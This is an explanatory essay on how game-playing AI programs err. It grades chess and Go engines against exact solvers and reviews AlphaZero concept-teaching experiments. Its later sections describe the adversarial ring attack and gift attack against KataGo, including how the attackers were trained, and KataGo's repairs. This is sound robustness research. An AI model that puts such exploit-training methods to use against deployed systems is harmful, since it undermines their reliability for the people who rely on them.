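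In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan used tablebases to grade moves from real games. They took about 200 million amateur games from an online chess server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players, and kept every position with at most six pieces. They counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the theoretical result, so they left out lost positions. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 tournament decisions.

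They measured how dangerous each position was by the share of its legal moves that were blunders, β. The error rates roughly fit a simple formula:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1) × β)

Here c is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. It came to about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. In a position with ten sound moves and ten blunders, an amateur would therefore blunder 10 times in 160, or about 6% of the time. The formula gives these rates:

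| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Skill may not explain the whole gap between the two groups, because many of the amateurs had only three minutes for the entire game.

The difficulty of the position mattered more than the player's rating. Among the amateurs, raising the share of possible moves that were blunders by 20 percentage points increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player almost always wins. Tournament players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than weak amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were.

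Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict which amateur decisions were blunders, using data in which half of them were. It was right 75% of the time using only the difficulty of the position, 55% using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty didn't improve the predictions. But when the researchers compared players in the same position, the program was right 62% of the time using ratings alone, so skill still made a difference.

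A reviewer can't calculate β for an unsolved position, because that requires knowing which moves are blunders. But people have some sense of which positions are likely to lead to blunders. In an online quiz, 720 participants saw pairs of positions and guessed which one the player had blundered in. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program, which used the tablebase.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win and was in no danger of losing, so giving up the win had no practical benefit. Stronger players may have learned a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, although the study doesn't establish the cause. A reviewer who sided with the stronger players there would be wrong more often than one who sided with the weaker players.

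### How often Leela Chess Zero makes them

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested it on every non-trivial position with three or four pieces where a mistake was possible. They compared a network from early in training with a strong one, both with no search and with a search of 400 simulations. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, a total of 20.6 million positions, gives these results:

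| Network and search | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early network, no search | 2,061,880 | 10.0% |
| Early network, 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong network, no search | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong network, 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% |

With search, the strong network made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none with three pieces. These rates aren't comparable with the human ones, because Haque and colleagues tested every position, including many that would never occur in a game, while the human data came from real games with up to six pieces.

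The mistakes were also spread unevenly across endings. With search, the strong network made no errors with a rook on each side, but 423 of its 714 errors came in the ending with one pawn on each side. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and without search the network chose a losing move in about 2% of them. Haque and colleagues found that the network erred more on types of position that are rare in the tablebase. The network had probably seen fewer of these in training, but the researchers did not check the training games.

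Search can also replace a good move with a bad one. In one position, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. Leela's network gave the pawn move a slightly higher prior (35.6% against 34.8%), so without search it picked the winning move. But it evaluated the position after the king move as slightly better (0.146 against 0.105), so searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move. At about 2,200 simulations the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 onwards Leela played the pawn move.

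Other tests found more errors, though some measured only the networks. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish gave away 1.47% of the wins and 1.67% of the draws, and Leela gave away 1.32% and 1.07%. When White had a queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions came when White was already attacking the pawn, which a person would normally take. When the researchers added a small search in four of the endings, both programs made far fewer mistakes.

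A long search doesn't remove every error, either. A forced checkmate can be proved by checking every defence, even when there are too many pieces for a tablebase. *Chess AI* (2021) reports that Leela searched 60 million positions in a corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed ending, without finding the forced mate. Leela spent 92.5% of the search on a different first move, partly because its network gave that move about twice the prior probability of the right one.

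### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebase for the full board, but a solver can work out some of its endgames exactly. Late in a game, safe stones may divide the board into small areas, so that a move in one doesn't affect the others. The solver analyzes each area separately, then compares how much a move in each would gain. If one move gains at least as much as any other in every circumstance, it is best. Otherwise the solver searches the few remaining candidates. It can solve some endgames that are more than 60 moves long.

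Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, used such a solver to grade KataGo. They started with 22 problems from a 1994 book on the mathematics of Go by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so White can't afford to lose even one point. They also used versions of the problems with clearer boundaries between areas, positions from games that the solver had played perfectly, and simplified versions of one problem. This is how often KataGo's strong network chose a correct move:

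| Positions | Number | No search | 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The original problems are hard because most have only one or two winning moves. Many positions in the last two groups have between four and ten. KataGo then played the solver from the positions in those groups, using 500 simulations a move. It won every game from the simplified problems but only 90.8% from the perfect games. Even a low error rate adds up over a game, since a player with a 1% chance of making a losing mistake on each of ten moves keeps the win only about 90% of the time.

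KataGo sometimes kept the win without playing the strongest move. In 125 positions from the perfect games, one kind of move was clearly worth the most. With 100 simulations, KataGo kept the win 97.6% of the time in these positions but chose that kind of move only 85% of the time. Its weaker winning moves resemble AlphaGo's slack moves, although KataGo takes the score into account.

More search didn't reliably help KataGo. As Husna and Müller increased the search from 100 to 102,400 simulations, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem the only winning move is at K1, but KataGo never rated its chance of winning with that move above 40%. After 25,600 simulations, nearly all of its search was on F11, which loses. In another problem it found a winning move after about 1,600 simulations but switched to a losing one when it searched longer, so using a longer search to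 check the move would have rejected a correct answer.

These problems are artificial, so KataGo's 26% failure rate on the original problems with a small search does not estimate how often it errs in ordinary games. Its errors on the problems typically lose very little territory. In endgames with long corridors of similar value, for example, it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. But an opponent who tries to provoke errors can make it lose far more than a point or two.

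Awari, an African board game played with seeds, is simple enough that researchers have solved it from the first move. Before that, players had assumed that the two top programs, Marvin and Softwari, played almost perfectly. According to Husna and Müller, the solution showed that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

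## AlphaZero's chess and the grandmasters who studied it

AlphaZero's best-known chess moves came in positions with far too many pieces for a tablebase, so grandmasters had to judge them by analysis and with other engines. The fullest attempt is the book *Game Changer* (2019), in which the English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan set out to explain the program's strategies to human players. According to The Week in Chess' *Game Changer (AlphaZero)* (2019), they studied more than two thousand games that DeepMind had not published.

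There is little evidence that named grandmasters dismissed AlphaZero's moves as mistakes. Most of the recorded reactions are admiring, and some players found the style familiar. *Game changer*, Keene's (2019) review of the book, reports the book's conclusion that AlphaZero played like Kasparov, sacrificing material for the initiative while keeping its king safe. Some moves still puzzled grandmasters, but they were studying the games after AlphaZero had beaten a leading engine, so they had good reason to look for the point of a strange move before condemning it.

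### A pawn move that took a grandmaster time to understand

Sadler describes one such case in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, an article on a later engine match. AlphaZero played White against Stockfish in 2018. After 14 moves, material was level, and a black pawn on h6 was attacking White's knight on g5. AlphaZero left the knight there and played 15.a4, moving a pawn one square on the other side of the board.

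Black can't safely take the knight. After 15...hxg5 16.hxg5, White's rook on h1 has a clear path to h8, and White's pawn attacks the black knight that guards h7. If that knight retreats to e8, for example, White's queen moves from c2 to h7, checkmate.

This explains why AlphaZero could ignore the threat, but not why it chose a4. The pawn had been standing on a3, and once it moved, White's other rook could use that square to reach the third row and swing across towards the black king. Sadler writes that the move took him "some quality time to understand", and that none of his engines were impressed. He was unsure what White intended after the natural reply 15...a6. He eventually worked out an answer, and when he later asked AlphaZero, its plan was the same as his. (In the game Stockfish played 15...Qd7, which Sadler calls unnatural.)

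Sadler was puzzled by the move but didn't call it a mistake, and he came to regard the plan as exceptionally strong. AlphaZero's answer confirmed that he had understood its plan, but not that the plan was best. The only independent evaluations in his account come from his engines, which rated the plan less highly than AlphaZero did. They may have been too weak to evaluate it correctly, and only a stronger engine of a different design could show whether they were.

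Another much-discussed move comes from the tenth game that DeepMind published from its first match with Stockfish. AlphaZero, again White, was a knight and a pawn down, and its queen stood in the corner on h1. At move 26 the queen had an open line up the edge of the board to a pawn on h7, next to the black king. Black's queen's rook and one knight were still on their starting squares, far from the defence. A forum user, FWCC, in *AlphaZero SF game 10 Does Your Engine Find 29Qh3?*, thought the queen looked out of play, though, like something from science fiction.

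AlphaZero played 29.Qh3 and went on to win. FWCC reported that the latest Stockfish did not consider the move, and that engines preferred a bishop check, 29.Bd4+, and rated the position equal. AlphaZero was a knight and a pawn down, so an equal rating meant it had some compensation for the material, but the engines differed from AlphaZero on how much and on how to continue. FWCC was a chess enthusiast, so this report is evidence of how engines judged the move, not how grandmasters did.

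### The dispute over the matches

AlphaZero's reputation in chess began with a 100-game match in 2017, in which it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. chess24 lists the main complaints: too little memory, an unusual number of processor cores and a fixed minute for every move. Stockfish stores evaluated positions in a hash table so that it doesn't have to search them again. With 64 search threads, a small table fills up quickly. *Alpha Zero*, a forum critique, quotes a table size of one gigabyte from DeepMind's paper and calls it small. ChessBase later gave the figure as 32 megabytes, which would have limited Stockfish far more.

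The fixed minute per move mattered because Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical positions and spend longer on them. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reports the same objection and adds that engines and humans nearly always play with a time budget for the whole game. According to a critique reposted on Lichess, DeepMind had also used a year-old version of Stockfish, and a match under more normal conditions would have produced many more draws.

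DeepMind published the results of a larger match in *Science* in 2018, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six, according to *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022). The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as the critique had predicted. AlphaZero's score, counting a draw as half a win, fell from 64% to about 57%, and its rating lead shrank from about 100 points to about 50. The critics were probably right that the first match had exaggerated the gap, although other changes between the matches could have contributed. But AlphaZero still won clearly, so bad settings don't fully explain the first result.

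Neither result shows that any particular AlphaZero move was best. In one game from the first match, Stockfish gave up a knight for two pawns with 13.Ncxe5 and eventually lost to AlphaZero's extra material. *alphazero skepticism* (2017), a post on a chess club's blog, names two moves that seem sounder, 13.Qc3 and 13.Be3. The game is better evidence of a doubtful decision by Stockfish than of a discovery by AlphaZero.

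If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, Stockfish must have made a losing mistake in every game AlphaZero won, however brilliant the sacrifices were. A sacrifice may have made that mistake more likely, which is a good practical reason to play it, but another move might have worked as well or better.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Sadler worked out AlphaZero's plans by studying its games as a grandmaster would, so he was likely to notice ideas that grandmasters already had words for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to find ideas that humans lacked (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). An earlier paper, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found that AlphaZero's network represents many human chess concepts, even though it was never trained on human games.

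When the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these activations, written as a vector v with one weight per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly a position contains the concept.

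To find such a vector, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line from the same position that it rejected. They then looked for the vector with the smallest total weight that satisfied this condition at every step t of the two lines:

v · (activations in the preferred line at t) ≥ v · (activations in the rejected line at t)

Suppose a layer had only three activations. The preferred line passes through positions with activations (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 4), and the rejected line through (2, 3, 1) and (1, 0, 2). Only the third number is higher in the preferred line at both steps, so the vector (0, 0, 1) separates the two lines using a single weight. The real layers had 16,384 activations, so many vectors could separate one pair of lines by accident. The researchers reduced that risk by adding more rejected lines that branched off at later moves. When AlphaZero played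 a line to avoid something, they reversed the inequality, requiring higher values in the rejected line.

The researchers chose which layers to search by comparing 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from grandmasters' games. In one late layer, AlphaZero's positions varied along 8,269 independent directions and the human positions along 7,857. In the layer that produces the policy, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't. That may well be true, but the count doesn't measure whether the extra patterns help to win games.

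To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned only near the end of its training, they also focused on positions where two late versions of its network preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

Most of the vectors were useless because they described familiar ideas or fitted only one position. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. For each concept, the researchers collected positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line satisfied the condition above. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that matched the final network's first choice less than 20% of the time. They trained it to copy the final network on some of these positions, then tested it on the rest.

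Students learned much faster from a concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set, a student reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. But training on a concept's positions also improved the student's play in random positions, and by more than training on random positions did, so part of what it learned was useful well beyond the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

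For the novelty filter, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main patterns in human games, and again from the main patterns in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the smaller error regardless of how many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts. Grandmasters may already know a concept that passes the filter, because the filter compares games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a player may understand an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

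### The grandmasters' scores

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four players who took part: former world champion Vladimir Kramnik; Gukesh Dommaraju, who became world champion in 2024; former women's world champion Hou Yifan; and French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published paper doesn't identify which player received which scores.

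Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts that none of the others were given. In the first phase, they solved about four puzzles per concept, choosing a move and explaining their thinking. In the second, which was for teaching and not scored, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and predicted continuation. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random and did not tell the grandmasters what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

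| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before teaching | Matched AlphaZero after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be correct for 7 out of 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

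### Moves that did not look natural

In one puzzle the grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, inviting Black to chase the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seems to waste a move, but a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. According to Schut and colleagues, that exchange leaves White better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the black king is exposed, but lost if the pawn isn't there.

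Provoking a weakness is a standard idea, and every grandmaster knows queen sacrifices, but it was unusual to combine them at move 9, when the sacrifice was still only one possibility among many. Anyone who has seen the line can check it with any engine, so the move is much easier to assess than AlphaGo's move 37.

Another puzzle for the same concept began with the quiet move 21.Qd2. In AlphaZero's main line, White later sacrifices its b4 pawn by advancing it, which opens lines in front of White's own king on b1. The grandmaster missed the idea at first. Afterwards they could explain that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn and prepares the b-pawn's advance, though they still called that plan "not natural". This grandmaster matched AlphaZero on none of the concept's four puzzles before teaching and on two afterwards.

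In a third example, which illustrates a different concept, White's queen and rooks are massed against Black's king on f8. Schut and colleagues expect most players to continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdrew its queen to c1 and began moving its pieces to the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

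The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever", "very nice" and "something new". They knew these solutions came from a program far stronger than themselves, so some of the praise may have been deference like Kasparov's to Deep Blue. But the 2023 version records that one of them called AlphaZero's 58...g4 "practically definitely a wrong move". This is the clearest rejection of an AlphaZero chess move by a top player, though an anonymous one. "Practically" is ambiguous here, because chess players often use it to mean "in a real game". If the grandmaster meant it that way, they might have accepted that the move was sound in theory.

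### How much the experiment shows

The study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 extra puzzles can't produce a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, instead of seven. It is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error would make it.

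A bigger problem is that the grandmaster experiment had no control group. The researchers compared concept lessons with lessons on random positions when they taught the student programs, but not when they taught the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen puzzles in which AlphaZero rejected the obvious move, a strong player could start rejecting obvious moves, and would score better without having learned any of the concepts.

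Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that world-class players already look for hidden ideas in any position they analyse, so such a hint should help them less than it would help other players. That is plausible, but they could easily have tested it. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles from unrelated concepts before taking the same final test. The researchers could also have mixed in positions where the obvious move is best, to see whether the teaching made grandmasters miss it.

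The scores also treat AlphaZero's move as the only right answer, so a grandmaster who found an equally good move got no credit. According to the 2023 version, at least one puzzle was a drawn position with many viable moves, where a player could differ from AlphaZero without making any mistake in theory. And if the puzzles came from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, a player could be marked wrong for choosing a move that another superhuman program preferred. Strictly, the scores show only that the grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero. They probably also learned something about chess, since AlphaZero is much stronger than they are, but the scores don't measure that separately.

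The results suggest that many of these moves were unfamiliar to human experts rather than beyond them. The four players found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before any teaching, and in nearly half after seeing a few solved examples with no explanation in words. They could often explain a move's purpose once they had seen the continuation. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero attaches less importance to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

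That conclusion applies only to ideas that passed the researchers' filters. They had discarded nearly all the concepts because another program couldn't learn them easily or already knew them, so the experiment was unlikely to include an idea that grandmasters couldn't grasp. Even with the concepts that remained, the grandmasters missed 27 of the last 51 puzzles. More time might have helped, and Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds.

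Outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. But the researchers published all the puzzles, so anyone can run them through Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero and count how many have a single best move, how many have several, and how many AlphaZero got wrong.

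## KataGo's blind spot and the 2026 match with Shin Jinseo

Checking a disputed move with a second engine works only if that engine doesn't make the same error. In 2022, researchers found a kind of position that several of the strongest Go programs misjudge in the same way, though someone who has played for only a few months might find the right move.

### The encircled group

A connected group of stones needs at least one liberty, an empty point next to it, to stay on the board. In the positions that KataGo misjudges, its stones form a closed ring around a small enemy group, and the opponent then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. Instead it plays elsewhere, still estimating that it will win, until the opponent fills the ring's last liberty and captures the whole ring.

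Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found this weakness by training a program only to beat KataGo, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The team's first attacker had won by a trick with the rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game under a computer ruleset that doesn't remove dead stones before counting. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that people normally remove dead stones first, and that KataGo would then have won. Wang's team barred KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker, which discovered the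 ring. The objection doesn't apply to this attack, because the attacker really captures KataGo's stones. It also worked against KataGo without the ban on passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 simulations. Running ten million simulations can take more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

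In one game that the team analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker started a small group that would normally be judged dead, then played mostly on the second and third lines while KataGo took over the centre. From move 74 the attacker spent more than 100 moves encircling KataGo's ring-shaped group in the top left, with help from the "dead" stones. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the group with a simple move and won by a huge margin. In games like this, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

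The ring itself seems to cause the error. Wang and colleagues built a position in which swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones breaks the ring without changing the score, the best moves, or which groups survive. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently.

### Bad moves that win

An expert would call the attacker's play poor. The researchers let the public play against it for a month on the online server KGS, where it finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another.

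An expert who marked the attacker's moves as mistakes would be right in theory. The attacker starts from a roughly even position and soon reaches one that it would lose against competent play, so at least some of its moves must be losing mistakes. But against KataGo, the same moves are excellent practical choices. The players can't be ranked in a single order of strength by their wins and losses, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human who plays normally, and novices beat the attacker.

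A human can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the authors, learned the method from the attacker's game records and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won when he gave it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the attack against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, so a reviewer who used one of those programs to check KataGo's move could get the same wrong answer.

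Giving KataGo more time isn't a dependable check either. The team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an early version of the attacker and found the last position in each where it could still have won. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten when it ran the 1,600 simulations it had used in the game, but a winning move in eight when it ran 500,000. The fully trained attacker, however, sets traps that take longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million simulations per move, its first choice was still a losing move after a billion simulations.

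### Mistakes that amateurs could confirm

Lan and colleagues looked for errors without playing whole games. They took a position in which KataGo chose a good move, added one or two stones that made no difference to the game, and checked whether it switched to a bad move. The added stones usually went deep inside territory one side already controlled. The same move should be good in both positions, so this is close to a consistency check, which finds errors by testing whether a program's answers agree with one another.

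The researchers used KataGo with 800 simulations to decide which stones were meaningless and which replies were errors. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it changed the win rate by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. A reply counted as an error if it lowered the win rate by at least 50 percentage points. The added stones could cause the same mistakes in these evaluations, so the researchers also had KataGo evaluate the position after the move that had been best before they added the stones.

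They tested KataGo on 19 games that a version of AlphaGo had played against itself. When KataGo used no search or up to 25 simulations, they found such an error in every game. At 50 simulations they found one in 13 of the 19. (The paper's summary gives 58% for this, but its detailed results list that figure for a different test, in which the added stones distort KataGo's win rate.)

The researchers then showed 100 examples from all their experiments to three amateurs ranked from 2 kyu to 5 dan. In 90% of cases the amateurs quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless. They confirmed every bad move that a program had chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. Programs that look ahead avoid the most obvious errors, so their remaining errors are harder for people to confirm.

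Even the 70% shows only that the amateurs could recognise an error when someone pointed it out, because they saw the original position, the good move and the bad move side by side. A person reviewing an ordinary game sees one position and one move, with no hint that the move may be a mistake.

The positions are also artificial. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's network takes recent moves into account, so the added stones make it look as if KataGo itself has just chosen a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found that many of the errors came from relying too much on the last move. When they averaged the network's output over two orders of the same moves, the share of games with an error fell from 100% to 89% for two added stones, and from 84% to 58% for one. The ring attack avoids this problem because its positions arise from legal play in which KataGo chooses all its own moves.

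### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo ran only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

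In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested later versions of this repair and two others. For the second repair, they trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds to expose KataGo to many variants of the attack. For the third, they replaced the type of network. Wu had suggested that KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, learns a local rule for judging whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The new program beat professionals in two of three games.

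| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attack | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | Ring | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | Ring | 78% |

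The convolutional network is therefore at most one cause of the blind spot. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how to judge a ring.

The "gift" attack was new. KataGo plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, and then needs to capture one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids, and the gift would have gained KataGo nothing even without the rule.

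The two repairs that trained KataGo on attacks worked well against those attacks but failed against a newly trained attacker. They did make attacks harder. Against the program trained over nine rounds, for example, a separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096.

Morse told Lantz in 2026 that the obvious versions of the ring attack no longer work, because KataGo has trained on the positions it used to get wrong. He believes many other weaknesses exist. Tseng and colleagues attacked no network newer than May 2024, so their results can't confirm or refute his claims about the current one. But earlier repaired networks also withstood the known attacks and then lost to newly trained attackers, so the fact that the old attacks failed in 2026 is poor evidence that the weakness is gone.

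### Recognising a mistake and finding it

Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would defend correctly against their attacks virtually 100% of the time. They call a program "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never hand one of its decisions to an ordinarily skilled human who would reliably do much better. None of the programs they tested met this standard. The definition requires an all-knowing observer because a human choosing when to step in would have to foresee the program's errors, as would a real reviewer.

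Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Ring-shaped groups are very rare in ordinary games, so even an expert who checked every move of thousands of games might never have seen KataGo misjudge such a group. Exposing the error took an opponent that kept steering games towards it.

The ring may also make people seem better at recognising KataGo's errors than they are. Morse notes that it became famous partly because humans could understand it so easily, and that there is no reason to expect the same of KataGo's other errors. Researchers can show a reader a ring that is about to die, but an error that loses three points through a slight misjudgement of the centre would be much harder to demonstrate.

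### The handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in every game, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. Together, these terms gave Shin a head start of about 18 points.

Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves, according to 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He won the second with a strategy he had prepared for more than a month, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간 [세계바둑산책⑧]*, a 20 July column in the Korean Financial News. He won the third by 11.5 points. Morse says the ring attack played no part in either win.

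PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention the handicap. The article also says Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. But he had already won game two by the 20th, and Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier, without a handicap, by using the ring.

### The strange third move

KataGo's first move in game one was a three-space high approach, the third stone on the board after Shin's two. An approach is a move towards an opponent's corner stone, and players usually make it from closer in. Morse found the move so odd that he assumed KataGo was using its handicap mode.

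Morse recalls Shin saying in an interview after the game that he thought the same. Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of always choosing the best move, and he defended too much. When KataGo forced him to be more active, he felt he had to make up for his earlier caution, started a fight in the centre and lost it. This account is second-hand, but Shin had little reason to invent a misjudgement of his own.

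KataGo has a handicap mode because a program that is far behind can win only if its opponent makes mistakes, but an engine normally assumes that the opponent will find the replies its own search prefers. KataGo learned the mode by playing against copies of itself that search less. When a user tells KataGo that it is giving two stones, it works out how large a search advantage would make such a game even, then plays the way it learned to play with that advantage.

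A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can change the best move. Suppose a trap gains 10 points if the opponent falls for it and loses 2 if the opponent refutes it, while a solid move gains and loses nothing. An equally strong opponent refutes the trap 95% of the time, so it loses 1.4 points on average and the solid move is better. A weaker opponent refutes it only 60% of the time, so it gains 2.8 points on average and becomes the better move.

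Chess programs that give odds, for example by starting without a knight, have the same problem. An ordinary engine that is a knight down may exchange queens if that gives it the least bad evaluation, although exchanges make the opponent's extra knight easier to use. An odds-giving program does better to keep the queens on and complicate the position, even if its evaluation falls from four pawns behind to five. A grandmaster who checks that choice with an ordinary engine will see a one-pawn mistake, but in theory it isn't a mistake because the program was already losing.

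KataGo's third move almost certainly wasn't a mistake in theory either, because KataGo had started so far behind. The approach could still have lost points by a stronger engine's estimate, or lowered KataGo's chance of beating Shin. KataGo won the game, and Shin's reaction to the move apparently helped, but one game isn't enough evidence that the move was a good practical choice.

### Whether the mode was on

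Spectators could run KataGo on the same positions at home. According to Morse, KataGo extremely rarely plays such a move without the handicap mode. Its search has a small random element, so the move was possible without that mode, but he calls this "astoundingly unlikely". Like the 1 in 10,000 figure for AlphaGo's move 37, this measures how surprising the move was, not how bad it was.

Yet Morse also believes the mode was off or turned down for this match. He says the sponsors talked afterward about switching it on next year, along with a setting that lets KataGo think during its opponent's turn. If the mode was off, Shin and Morse both misread the move, although their inference was reasonable. Suppose KataGo would play this move in one game in 20 with the mode on and one in 10,000 with it off. Someone who was 99% sure the mode was off before seeing the move should then think it about 83%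 likely that it was on.

The match computer might also have used a different network, a different amount of search or other settings from the spectators' copies. The move remains unexplained, and no one has published the program's log and configuration from game one. Those records would probably settle the question, as Deep Blue's logs did for several of its moves.

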